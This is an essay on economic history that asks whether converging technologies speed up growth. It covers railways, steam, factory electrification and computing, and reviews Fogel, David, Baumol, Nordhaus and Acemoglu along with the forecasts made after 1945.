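The largest dispute about spillovers concerns American railways. In the 1960s most historians took it for granted that railways had transformed the economy. Robert Fogel pointed out that wide use is poor evidence of value. If rail freight had been slightly cheaper than canal freight and otherwise identical, everyone would have switched and the country would have gained almost nothing. He proposed to measure what he called the social saving:

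social saving = (cost per unit without railways − cost per unit with railways) × quantity carried by rail

The estimated saving from railways depends heavily on what is assumed to replace them. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, reports that if wagons had been the only alternative, Fogel's figure for 1890 would have exceeded a third of national income. With canals as the alternative, the saving on farm goods shipped between regions was about 1%. Fogel also studied the terrain and planned routes for 37 more canals, totaling 5,000 miles, that he thought would have been worth building without railways. He concluded that the saving on all freight was at most 4.7% of national income.

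Fogel meant this as an upper bound, because the formula assumes that people would have shipped the same goods over the same routes at any price. In reality, they would have shipped less at higher prices. Crafts (2004), in *Social Savings as a Measure of The Contribution of a New Technology*, says that allowing for this would roughly halve most such estimates. But Albert Fishlow, who made his own estimates for an earlier year, still thought decades later that the 1890 figure should be at least 10%.

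Estimates for other countries vary widely. In England and Wales the freight saving was 4.1% of national income in 1865 and 10.2% in 1890, but in Mexico it reached 31.5% in 1910. Crafts attributes much of the variation to water transport, since countries that already had good canals or coastal shipping gained less from rail. The same was true within the United States. Leunig notes that Fishlow credited the trunk lines with only 8% of the total saving, because many of them followed routes already served by canals. Railways were worth most where they replaced wagons, because transport there had been a bottleneck.

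Railways benefited passengers too. Leunig (2006) calculated in *Time is money* that by 1912 the social saving from rail passenger travel in England and Wales was 14% of national income, most of it the value of faster journeys. The benefit falls to 6% after allowing for trips people would not have made at the old speeds and fares.

Fogel's critics objected more to what the formula omits. Paul David argued in 1969 that cheaper transport lets firms sell to a bigger market, so they can produce on a larger scale at lower cost. He suggested that the true benefit could be ten times the social saving, but named no industries where larger markets had lowered costs in this way. Leunig gives the example of Sears, whose 1897 mail-order catalogue had 786 pages and depended on quick delivery across the country.

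More recent work has replaced the comparison of freight rates with a measure called market access. A county has good market access if it can ship cheaply to many people. In the simplified form given by Hornbeck (2025), in *Amplified Gains from Transportation*, the access of county c is

MA_c = Σ τ_cd^(−θ) × L_d

where the sum runs over every other county d, L_d is that county's population, τ_cd is the cost of trade between the two, and θ measures how sharply trade falls as costs rise. The advantage is that a new line hundreds of miles away changes a county's access. Researchers can therefore study counties that gained from distant construction, and worry less that railway companies had simply built track in places that were about to grow anyway.

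*Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2016) used this method to estimate that removing the railways in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60%. That amounts to a loss of only 3.2% for the whole economy. Fogel's comparable figure was 2.7%, so the two methods nearly agree when the new one is applied only to farming.

*Growth Off the Rails* (2024) studied manufacturing and estimated a much larger gain. In the census data, manufacturers in a typical county spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of revenue. Hornbeck and Rotemberg interpret the gap as a sign that firms were producing too little, because they had market power or couldn't borrow enough to expand. If a better railway connection led such firms to sell another $100 of goods, they used only about $80 of inputs, and society gained the other $20, a gain that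 Fogel's formula assumes is zero.

They estimate that, with the total American population held fixed, a lack of railways would have shrunk the economy by 5.5% in 1890 through this channel alone. Adding Fogel's 2.7% makes 8.2%, about three times his figure. If a lack of railways would also have reduced immigration, the loss rises to 27%. Hornbeck estimates that Fogel's extra canals would have reduced it only to 24%.

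The 27% figure comes from a calculation in which workers stay as well off as before but their number can fall, so most of the loss comes from having fewer workers. For a question about technology, 8.2% is the better comparison. Both figures depend on the census having recorded firms' costs properly, since any cost it missed would be counted as a gain to society.

Even the larger estimates describe a fairly gradual change. Over sixty years, an 8.2% loss corresponds to about 0.14 percentage points of growth a year, and a 27% loss to about half a point. Hornbeck and Rotemberg also found that most of the gain came from factories using more inputs, and little from getting more out of the inputs they had. Railways made American manufacturing bigger, but these results are not evidence that manufacturing technology improved faster because of them.

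### Where a bottleneck sends inventors

Cotton provides better evidence of one invention leading to another. John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster, and spinners could no longer keep up. After inventors mechanised spinning in the 1760s and 1770s, there was more yarn than weavers could use, and in 1785 Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom.

Rosenberg used this case to explain why inventors attack one problem and not another. Ordinary economics leaves this open, because a firm gains as much from a pound saved on labour as from a pound saved on coal. He argued that inventors go after the most restrictive constraint. When one step in a process speeds up, the next step holds it back, and skilled people on the spot can see both the problem and the reward for solving it. He called the resulting chains of invention "compulsive sequences".

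Sometimes a solution is useful well beyond the original problem. In 1900 Frederick Taylor and his colleagues exhibited a steel tool that cut at 80 to 100 feet a minute, up from about 20 for earlier heavy cuts. Existing lathes couldn't stand the strain, so manufacturers redesigned nearly every part of them. They replaced crude pulleys with gears that an operator could change by moving a lever, an improvement useful far beyond the new steel. Henry Bessemer likewise began the work that led to his steelmaking process because he had designed a gun too powerful for cast iron.

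The bottleneck can also be a group of workers. Richard Roberts invented the self-acting mule, a largely automatic spinning machine, in 1825 after Manchester manufacturers asked him for help with a strike by skilled spinners.

A weak link reduces the incentive to improve other parts of a system, as in Kremer's model, but it makes fixing the weak link unusually valuable. If inventors respond, the bottleneck will tend to shift to another input, and a forecast that assumes today's slowest input will always be slow will be too pessimistic.

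Bottlenecks can take decades to solve. Spinning machines came about thirty years after the flying shuttle, and the whole sequence from Kay to Roberts took 92 years. Some bottlenecks are never solved. Rosenberg gives the example of 16th-century armourers, who worked ingeniously to protect against firearms but failed, even as a suit came to weigh as much as 100 pounds or more. He also admits that historical examples prove nothing by themselves. They are also a biased sample, because histories of invention mostly record the problems that somebody solved.

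### Steady growth in steam, slow acceleration outside it

A strong feedback loop between steam, coal, iron and railways should have made steam power grow at an increasing rate. On Crafts's figures, steam horsepower per worker grew by 4.3% a year in 1760–1800, 3.9% in 1800–30, 4.2% in 1830–50, 5.2% in 1850–70 and 3.9% in 1870–1910. Apart from the modest rise in 1850–70, it grew at a steady exponential rate for 150 years, doubling about every 17 years.

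The economy as a whole did accelerate. TFP growth rose from about zero in 1760–80 to 0.3% a year over the next half-century and 0.75% from 1831 to 1873, then stayed at 0.75% until 1899. Steam accounts for only part of that rise, and its part can be explained without a strong feedback loop. An industry that grows steadily at 4% a year in a slower-growing economy becomes a larger share of it. Stationary steam engines earned 0.1% of national income in the first period and 2.2% in the last, so the same growth rate in steam added far more to growth in the whole economy.

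The feedback loop may have helped even though the rate of progress was steady. Mines got deeper and the easy improvements to engines ran out, so the growth of steam might have faded without better ironworking and transport. The evidence fits a weak feedback loop, perhaps strong enough to keep progress going but too weak to make it explosive. There were also thresholds, such as Wilkinson's accurate cylinder and the long-distance steamship, and bottlenecks, the most serious of which was probably the lack of a good high-pressure boiler. It is harder to say whether the improvements also multiplied one another, because Crafts's method is designed to add up the contributions of engines, railways and ships.

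Steam made its largest contribution about 140 years after Newcomen's pump. Much of that delay occurred because water wheels, canals and sailing ships were decent substitutes. They let the economy grow while steam technology was still poor, but they also made each improvement in steam worth less.

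## Why did factories take decades to gain from electric power?

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and American factories probably started driving machines with it the next year. Yet manufacturing productivity rose slowly until about 1919, and then surged. The usual explanation is that factory owners at first just replaced steam engines with electric motors, and gained little until they rebuilt their factories around the motor. Newer studies complicate this explanation because they show that places with cheap hydropower gained much sooner.

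### From one engine to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the older factories worked, based on engineers' accounts from the time. A steam engine or water wheel turned a line shaft, a metal rod about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the building. Belts connected it to shorter shafts, and more belts connected those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shaft. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. Turning the shafts took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

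The first electric motors changed only what turned the factory's shafts. When an engineer visited the Ponemah textile mill in Connecticut in 1895, the motors were in the basement near the steam engines they had replaced, and a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Electricity let the mill draw power from a dam upriver, but the work inside went on as before. Small firms had more to gain. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* cites an 1891 lecture that put coal use at 7 to 10 pounds per horsepower-hour for small steam engines and as little as 1.5 for large ones. A small printer could therefore save money by buying power from a central station, while a large mill was better off keeping its engine.

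In the 1890s some manufacturers switched to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant at Schenectady had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 workshops. A firm could shut down one department while the others kept running, and coal use typically fell by 20–25%. Group drive also gave architects some freedom, though the machines within each group still had to line up. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to run with belts from a single shaft.

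Unit drive, with a motor on every machine, removed the remaining shafts. Managers could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, and move one without disturbing the rest. Cranes could travel overhead where the belts had been. The US Government Printing Office added forty presses without enlarging its floor.

Unit drive usually cost more to install than group drive. Each motor had to be large enough for its own machine's peak load, so together the motors often had five to seven times the capacity of one shared motor. Savings on power could hardly justify the extra expense. Energy for the machines was only 0.5–3% of the cost of production, so saving a quarter of it would have cut total costs by at most 0.75%. But in 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20–30% or more with the same floor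 space, machinery and workers. These reports came from early adopters of electrification, so the typical gain was probably smaller. Even so, a calculation like Fogel's for the railways, comparing the costs of steam and electric horsepower, would have left out nearly all of the gain in output.

### The parts that lagged behind

By 1904 most engineers expected unit drive to become the standard for nearly all large machine tools. Devine concludes that unit drive didn't become the main form of electric drive until after the First World War, partly because several other things had to improve first.

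The motor was one reason. Nikola Tesla invented an alternating-current motor in 1888 that was smaller, simpler and cheaper than the direct-current kind. It also gave off no sparks, which mattered in a textile mill full of lint. But its speed was hard to vary, and many machines needed several speeds. Engineers had no good solution, but the problem shrank because manufacturers began to use specialised machines that each ran within a narrow range of speeds.

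The machines also had to change. In 1901 toolmakers generally still designed them for belts. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30% of their products for unit drive, but one engineer complained that real progress would require designing the motor and the tool for each other. A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend.

The supply of power also delayed the gains. In 1909, factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57%. Large steam turbines could produce power cheaply, but only for a utility with enough customers to use it. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electricity company, merged small utilities and their markets into one system. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that political changes let utilities escape regulation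 by town governments and raise money more easily. Utilities' prices fell substantially in real terms after 1914–17.

Buying a motor did not automatically raise output, so manufacturers also needed advice. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend them motors and do the engineering and installation for free.

Thomas Hughes, a historian who studied Insull and other builders of power systems, called a component that holds back a growing system a "reverse salient". In military use, the term means a section of the front line that has fallen behind the rest. In Hughes's account, engineers turn the lag into a well-defined problem and try to solve it. If they can't solve it within the system, somebody may build a rival system, as happened when direct current proved too expensive to send over long distances and alternating current replaced it. Rosenberg similarly argued that bottlenecks attract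 inventors, but Hughes counted companies, laws and finance as parts of the system along with machines. His broader definition suits factory electrification, because town councils could obstruct it as much as belt-driven lathes could.

Management was another part of the system. Devine's earlier report says the business historian Alfred Chandler credited much of the productivity improvement after the war to large firms whose salaried managers coordinated the flow of goods between units. Over five years, Henry Ford cut the time it took to turn ore in the mine into a finished car from 14 days to 3.4. Ford also owned mines, ships and a railway, so better factory layouts can explain only part of the reduction.

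### Slow growth, then a surge

The figures in Devine's two papers show how long it took for electric power to affect productivity in American manufacturing:

| | Electric motors' share of power for machines | Steam engines' share | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 78% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 146 | 70 |
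| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electricity's share of factory power rose from 5% to 53%, yet output per hour grew by only about 1.2% a year, slightly slower than in the 1890s. In the 1920s, output per hour grew by 5.6% a year. According to David and Wright, total factor productivity had also grown slowly, by less than 1% a year for some three decades, before rising by 76% between 1919 and 1929. At 1% a year, that gain would have taken 57 years, so it counts as a discontinuity even though it was spread over a decade.

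In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used this delay to argue that it was too early to be disappointed by computers. He thought it made sense for owners to wait rather than scrap steam-powered factories that still worked. Many added motors to the old shafting instead, and had to pay for two systems. The horsepower data support him. From 1909 to 1919, manufacturers added 11 million horsepower of electric motors, but the capacity of the steam engines driving machines directly fell by only about half a million. In the next decade it fell by 4.6 million. The fall in output per unit of capital before 1919, and its recovery afterwards, also fit this explanation.

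Statisticians may also have missed some of the early gains. Suppose a factory with 100 workers takes five of them off production for a year to plan a new layout and train the others. Measured output falls by 5%, although the firm has created something valuable, because statisticians don't count a better layout as a product. When output later rises, they don't count the layout as an input either, so productivity growth looks faster than it is. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the "productivity J-curve", because a graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

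This effect would have to be large to account for much of the delay. Uncounted investment would have to rise from nothing to almost a tenth of all output to hide one percentage point of growth a year for ten years. Steady uncounted investment, even at a high level, wouldn't reduce measured growth. The J-curve therefore more plausibly explains part of the slow growth before 1919 than all of it.

Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests shared causes. David found that it sped up more in industries that had installed more motor capacity. This relationship could statistically account for about half of the overall acceleration of five percentage points, but it is a correlation and does not account for the other half.

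David and Wright think much of the rest came from changes in the labour market. The war and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 real hourly pay in industry was 50–70% higher than a decade before. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. Ford's assembly methods were also spreading, helped by his openness about them, and they worked better with power delivered by wires than by shafts. In a later version of the paper, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), David and Wright conclude that the impact of a new technology typically depends on "conjunctions in timing" like these.

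Factory electrification is closer than steam to what people mean by technological convergence. Several developments with separate histories came together and produced a sharp acceleration. There is also some evidence that they reinforced one another. Industries with larger gains in output per worker tended to have larger gains in output per machine too, whereas merely replacing workers with machines should have produced the opposite pattern.

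From 1929 to 1953, output per hour in manufacturing grew by about 2.1% a year, much slower than in the 1920s but faster than before 1919. The Depression and the Second World War make those years hard to compare with others. Still, the pattern looks more like a large one-off gain from rebuilding factories, plus a moderate rise in the long-run growth rate, than the start of an accelerating feedback loop.

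### Did cheap power matter more than reorganisation?

The evidence for a long delay comes mainly from national figures, which could combine rapid gains in some places with none in others. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) uses census data on 142 industries in 134 urban areas between 1890 and 1940 to check this. It compares industries that had used a lot of power before electrification with those that had used little, and tests whether the gap grew faster in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant, where electricity was cheaper. This method removes the effect of anything that helped a whole county, such as a good harbour, or a whole industry, such as a new invention.

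By 1900, the productivity gap between industries that used a lot of power and those that used little was already growing faster near hydropower. By 1920, being near a hydropower plant had raised productivity in an industry at the 75th percentile of power use by about 10% relative to one at the 25th percentile. Power-intensive industries near hydropower also reorganised quickly. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, they had more capital, a larger share of low-skilled workers, a smaller share of craftsmen and a wider variety of occupations.

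Individual factories show similar gains. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, collected data on North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926 and found that those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not. The effects on workers were mixed.

Fiszbein and colleagues also found the long delay when they compared industries without using differences in location, which is consistent with the older timing. But they challenge the idea that reorganising a factory was in itself very slow. Where power was cheap, manufacturers seem to have done it within a decade. Most places had to wait for cheap power, and its price continued to depend on location for a long time. Even in 1947, being more than 70 kilometres from one of the early hydroelectric plants added about one cent per kilowatt-hour, roughly half the average price.

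However, the early local gains look modest next to the surge of the 1920s. The 10% is a difference in output per worker between groups of industries over three decades, so it isn't directly comparable with the 76% rise in TFP for manufacturing as a whole. Some of the 10% may also have come from the extra capital. Cheap power was probably enough for the early gains, while the much larger later ones also needed redesigned machines and new buildings.

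Factories were slow to reorganise largely because their layout was built into structures that lasted for decades. An owner who learned about unit drive at an engineering meeting in 1904 might still have had no reason to demolish a sound building. Know-how also spread slowly. According to David's 1990 paper, architects and engineers had to work out the new designs site by site, and the firms that did so couldn't keep the benefits to themselves because competitors hired their staff.

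Fast-growing industries had a smaller share of old capacity to replace. David found that the best electric factories appeared first in industries where demand was booming, such as tobacco and transport equipment. Output in the fastest-growing industries rose by about 10% a year in the first quarter of the twentieth century. At that rate output doubles in seven years, so if capacity grows in line with output, at least half of it is less than about seven years old. An industry that grows by 2% a year and never scraps a factory takes 35 years to build enough new capacity to make up half of its total. Some owners waited even longer to change, and one shoe factory in Maine was still using a motor to turn its line shafts in 1962.

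## Why has far cheaper computing not made the whole economy grow faster?

In 1990, Paul David compared computers with factory electrification and expected the economic gains to come later. Some came between 1995 and 2004, when growth in output per hour in American business roughly doubled. That growth then fell back to its old rate, although computers kept getting cheaper. Few inputs have ever improved as much as computing, so its history is a good test of what one technology can do when it improves far more than others.

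### A trillionfold improvement

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) estimates that computer performance has improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people did sums by hand, depending on the standard used. Nearly all of the gain came after a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War. An earlier version of the study, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), put the improvement over the whole century before the war at perhaps tenfold. Rapid gains later continued in chips, where transistor counts doubled about every two years, from 2,300 on the first logic chip in 1971 to 42 million on the Pentium 4 in 2000 (*Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*).

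American income per person shows no such break. It has grown at about 2% a year since 1870, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). The Depression and the Second World War moved it off that path temporarily, but electrification, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet did not visibly change the long-run growth rate.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer gives each of us about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet we are not 100 million times more productive. Over fifty years, that increase averages about 45% a year. Growth of 2% a year over the same period makes people about 2.7 times as rich.

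### Solow's puzzle and the surge of 1995–2004

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Reed College's *Case of the Day* describes how US productivity growth slowed considerably after about 1973 and stayed slow for about two decades while electronics spread through the economy.

One reason is that computers were still a small part of the economy. Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, puts the share of GDP paid to computers at about 2.5% before the dotcom boom. Nordhaus cites estimates that computer prices fell by 25–45% a year. Hulten's rule multiplies an industry's improvement by its share of the economy, so with a 2.5% share, a 25% annual improvement in computers adds only about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth.

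Growth then picked up. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, used growth accounting to estimate how much information technology (IT) contributed. Their figures cover output per hour in American business outside farming, in percentage points a year:

| | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More IT equipment and software per hour worked | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
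| Higher productivity in making IT | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Everything else | 0.79 | 1.56 | 0.92 |
| Total growth in output per hour | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |

IT contributed about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth during the surge, twice as much as before. Firms were buying computers, software and communications equipment together, and the contributions of all three rose after 1995 and fell after 2004. These products are complements. An online shop, for example, needs fast servers, working software and customers with an internet connection. The late 1990s are therefore the closest computing has come to what investors now call convergence.

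IT accounts directly for only half of the acceleration, because the contribution of everything else doubled too. Some of that other increase was probably a spillover from IT, as retailers and banks reorganised around networks much as factory owners had reorganised around motors, but some may have had nothing to do with computers. Growth accounting can't separate the two, since a better-run warehouse raises total factor productivity (TFP) whether or not computers made the improvement possible.

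The surge was also fairly small. Output per hour grew as much in nine years as it would have in 17 or 18 years at the earlier rate, and ended up about 14% above the old trend. By comparison, TFP in American manufacturing grew as much during the 1920s as it would have in 57 years at its earlier rate.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, describe a pattern that may explain why the surge ended. Some inventions, such as the light bulb, raise productivity growth while people are adopting them. Once nearly everyone has them, growth slows again, though output per hour stays higher. For example, a retailer that connects its tills to its warehouses keeps the gain in productivity but can't repeat it the next year.

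### How a fast-growing industry shrinks

William Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) explains why a fast-improving industry can matter less and less to overall growth. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, all on the same wage. Fifty make electronics and fifty are nurses, and people always want electronics and nursing in the same proportion. Output per electronics worker doubles every ten years, while a nurse can look after no more patients than before. Electronics firms then need fewer workers for each unit they sell, so some of their workers become nurses.

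| Year | Output per electronics worker | Electronics' share of workers and spending | Total output | Growth over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 | – |
| 10 | 2 | 33% | 1.33 | 33% |
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 1.60 | 20% |
| 30 | 8 | 11% | 1.78 | 11% |
| 40 | 16 | 6% | 1.88 | 6% |

Electronics improves at a steady 7% a year, but growth in the whole economy falls from about 2.9% a year in the first decade to 0.6% in the fourth. This slowdown is called the Baumol effect. Total output can never quite double, because even if electronics needed no workers, there would be only 100 nurses. People still get richer, with nearly twice as much of both products after forty years.

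The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. The example assumes fixed proportions, or σ = 0. At σ = 1, electronics would keep half of all spending, and the economy would grow by about 3.5% a year indefinitely. Above 1, electronics would take a growing share of spending as they got cheaper, and overall growth would speed up towards 7%. To judge whether one fast-improving technology can accelerate the economy, it therefore helps to check whether its share of spending is rising or falling.

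In *Baumol's Diseases* (2006, final version 2008), Nordhaus tested Baumol's predictions on American industries from 1948 to 2001. Relative prices rose in industries with slow technical progress. He found that an extra percentage point of productivity growth went with almost a full point of price decline (quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Baumol effect*), so most of the benefit went to buyers. Outside manufacturing, jobs and hours also tended to grow more slowly in industries with fast progress.

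People switched towards the products that were getting cheaper, so real output in industries with slow productivity growth fell relative to the rest. But they did not switch enough to stop those slow industries from taking a larger share of the economy. Nordhaus found that this shift lowered overall productivity growth. Baqaee and Farhi's estimate for 1948–2014 implies a moderate effect of no more than about 0.3 percentage points a year.

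### Computing's shrinking share of GDP

Computing fits Baumol's pattern after 2000 but not before. According to Jones, the share of GDP paid to computers rose from about 2.5% to 3.1% during the 1990s, then fell to about 2% over the next 25 years. During the boom, firms increased their use of computers faster than prices fell, perhaps because computers had so many new uses once they were networked. Since then, prices have fallen faster than use has grown. Jones reaches the same conclusion in slides from 2026, using a different measure that puts IT's share at roughly 3–4.5%.

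Jones also repeats the calculation that unlimited software would make the United States only about 2% richer, but this covers only the tasks that software does today. His essay then considers AI that replaces all cognitive labour, treated as half of the economy's inputs. Conversable Economist reports that GDP would then rise by 19%. That figure matches the same formula with σ = 0.2, while the 2% figure comes from σ = 0.5, so the two shouldn't be compared directly. At σ = 0.5, replacing all cognitive labour would double GDP.

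### Does uneven progress slow invention?

Baumol's argument is about where workers and spending go, but uneven progress might hold back growth more if it also slowed invention. For example, carmakers may have excellent engine software and safety sensors but be unable to design a much better electric car until batteries improve.

Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024), in *Bottlenecks*, tested this idea on 462 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2007, and on a wider set that included 42 industries outside manufacturing from 1987. For each five-year period, they asked whether an industry's TFP grew more slowly when its suppliers had progressed at very different rates. In simplified form, they estimated

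industry's TFP growth = a × (average of suppliers' TFP growth) + b × (variance of suppliers' TFP growth) + other factors

The variance is the average squared gap between each supplier's growth and the suppliers' mean. Both the mean and the variance give more weight to suppliers the industry spends more on. If inventions in different supplying industries are complements, b should be negative.

In the main estimate for manufacturing, a was 0.81 and b was −0.74. Suppose an industry spends equally on two suppliers and both raise their TFP by 10% over five years. The estimate implies that the industry's own TFP grows by 8.1%. If one supplier improves by 20% and the other doesn't improve, the average is still 10%, but the variance is 0.01 and the industry's gain falls slightly, to about 7.4%. Because the gaps are squared, widening the gap between the suppliers from 20 points to 100 makes this reduction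 25 times as large. An industry like computing, which improved far faster than the others, therefore has a big influence on the results.

Acemoglu and colleagues report that a doubling of the variance in TFP growth among an industry's suppliers was associated with about 0.9 percentage points less TFP growth in that industry over five years, or a little under 0.2 points a year. The variance across manufacturing industries roughly tripled after the mid-1970s, largely because of computers and electronics. They estimate that if suppliers' progress had stayed as even as in 1977–87, manufacturing TFP growth in 1997–2007 would have been 6.5% instead of 3.3% (totals for several years, not annual rates). The industries whose slow progress held others back included pharmaceuticals, printed circuit assembly and turbine generators. Makers of surgical instruments, gas engines and industrial valves were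 among those most held back.

A recession or some other outside event could have hit an industry and its suppliers at the same time, creating a misleading link between them. To address this, Acemoglu and colleagues predicted the American suppliers' progress from progress in the same industries in France, Germany and Britain. They got nearly the same result, although the European figures were only weak predictors. Uneven progress among suppliers in the following five years did not predict slower growth in the current period, as it might well have if the link were spurious. They found a similar pattern in patents, where fields that drew on unevenly advancing fields produced fewer patents of their own.

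The result still held when they left out computers and electronics, but the estimate became much less precise. They describe the size of the effect as "suggestive but far from definitive".

Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, are more sceptical, calling the harm from uneven progress "an intriguing conjecture". They point out that the main dataset looks very different from others and doesn't show the well-known changes in American productivity growth, including the speed-up of the mid-1990s. When they repeated the analysis with better data, though with the economy divided into fewer industries, uneven progress among suppliers was "if anything, good for growth".

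The timing of the surge also fits the theory poorly. American productivity grew fastest in the late 1990s, when chips were far ahead of most other products. Software and networks may have been catching up with chips at the time, which would have made progress more even among the inputs that mattered. But the study can't confirm this, because it measures unevenness among all of an industry's suppliers.

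If the theory is right, advocates of convergence are partly right, because the same average progress would do more good when spread across several technologies. Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns* quotes the researchers' prediction that productivity should take off rapidly once the lagging industries speed up, which they admit is "perhaps even rash". Because the results conflict, basing a forecast on that prediction would be unwise.

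### Nordhaus's tests for a coming acceleration

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked what we should see in the data beforehand if computing is eventually going to make growth accelerate sharply. In the model described in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, the number of workers is constant, capital improves by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and information capital is 1.25. Because σ is above 1, capital takes a growing share of income as it improves. The same 10% improvement then applies to a larger part of the economy each year, so growth speeds up. The improvement adds about half a percentage point to growth when information capital earns 5% of income, and five points when it earns 50%.

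Even in this model, the acceleration could take a long time. At σ = 1.25, a 10% improvement raises the ratio of capital's income to labour's by only about 2%. Without extra investment, information capital's share of income would take roughly 150 years to rise from 5% to half. Investment would shorten that, since a richer economy can buy more machines. But the early stages would still be easy to miss in the growth figures, so it is sensible to watch income shares too.

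Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model. According to Overcoming Bias, the data contradicted four of them. For example, productivity growth should have been rising, but it was slowing. The model also predicts that capital's share of income will approach 100%. Nordhaus concluded that the acceleration was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises his conclusion as no acceleration before 2100.

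In more recent figures, capital's share of income has risen only slightly, and most income still goes to workers. Jones starts his 2026 simulations with capital's share at 38.2%. Computers' share of GDP has fallen from about 3% to 2%, which is stronger evidence because Nordhaus's model requires the share of information capital to rise.

These tests show fairly convincingly that computing, as used until then, was not leading to explosive growth. They are much weaker evidence about AI. For most of their history, computers did a limited range of tasks and people did the rest, which kept σ low. A machine that could do nearly all of a worker's tasks would be a much closer substitute for the worker, and σ could rise above 1 with little warning in the earlier data. Jones and Tonetti deal with this by letting automation spread to new tasks over time.

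### Free digital goods and the growth that might have been lost

GDP measures some of the benefits of computing poorly. A free map on a phone may be very useful, but GDP includes little more than the phone and the advertising. Nordhaus found that the price of computing power had fallen much faster than official statistics showed. If those statistics understated the fall by ten percentage points a year, and final buyers spent 3% of GDP on computers, GDP growth would have been about 0.3 percentage points a year higher than reported.

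Mismeasurement would have to be much larger to explain the slowdown after 2004. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel's figures imply that output per hour in 2012 would have been about 12% higher if the surge had continued. The missing value would therefore have to be several times total spending on computers. That is possible, because people can value a free service far more than it costs to provide. But Acemoglu and colleagues give good reasons to doubt it in a 2023 draft of their paper. Statisticians almost certainly also missed a lot of growth after the Second World War, when many new consumer goods appeared, so showing that they miss some now isn't enough to explain the slowdown. Productivity also hasn't grown faster in the industries where output is easier to measure. And outside the IT industry, the heaviest users of IT have, if anything, had slower growth in output.

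A more serious objection is that growth might have slowed without computers. Jones argues that new ideas get harder to find, so an economy with only steam or electricity would have run into diminishing returns. On this view, each great invention, including computing, keeps growth at 2% for a few more decades.

Growth accounting gives a rough estimate of how much slower growth would have been without IT. Between 2004 and 2012, IT contributed 0.64 of the 1.56 percentage points of annual growth in output per hour. Subtracting that leaves 0.92, but this probably exaggerates the loss, because firms would have spent the money and the engineers' time on something else, just as Fogel argued that Americans without railroads would have dug more canals. Jones's explanation is plausible, but nobody can observe the economy without computers, and steady 2% growth is equally consistent with computing having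 mattered less than people think.

An invention can be very important without changing the growth rate. ARK forecasts growth of more than 7% a year, which is more than four percentage points above the historical 3%. At its peak, all of IT contributed about 1.5 percentage points a year.

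## What happened when nuclear power, spaceflight and computing advanced together after 1945?

In the 1960s, computing was one of several technologies that seemed about to transform the world. Utilities were ordering nuclear reactors, rockets were rapidly getting bigger and cheaper to use, and factories were automating. Forecasters extrapolated all these trends at once, which makes the period the closest precedent for today's claims about convergence. Chips went on to improve enormously, but reactors became more expensive in several of the leading countries, and the cost of reaching orbit stopped falling for decades.

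### One hundred innovations by the year 2000

The best-known forecast came from Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute think tank, and his colleague Anthony Wiener. In *Toward the Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener (1967) listed one hundred areas in which they thought innovation would "almost certainly occur" by the end of the century. They included much the same list in their book *The Year 2000* that year. The list covered widespread nuclear power, general use of automation, robots, reusable boosters for cheap space launches, permanent bases on the Moon, and computers throughout business. It also included paper clothes and artificial moons to light up large areas at night.

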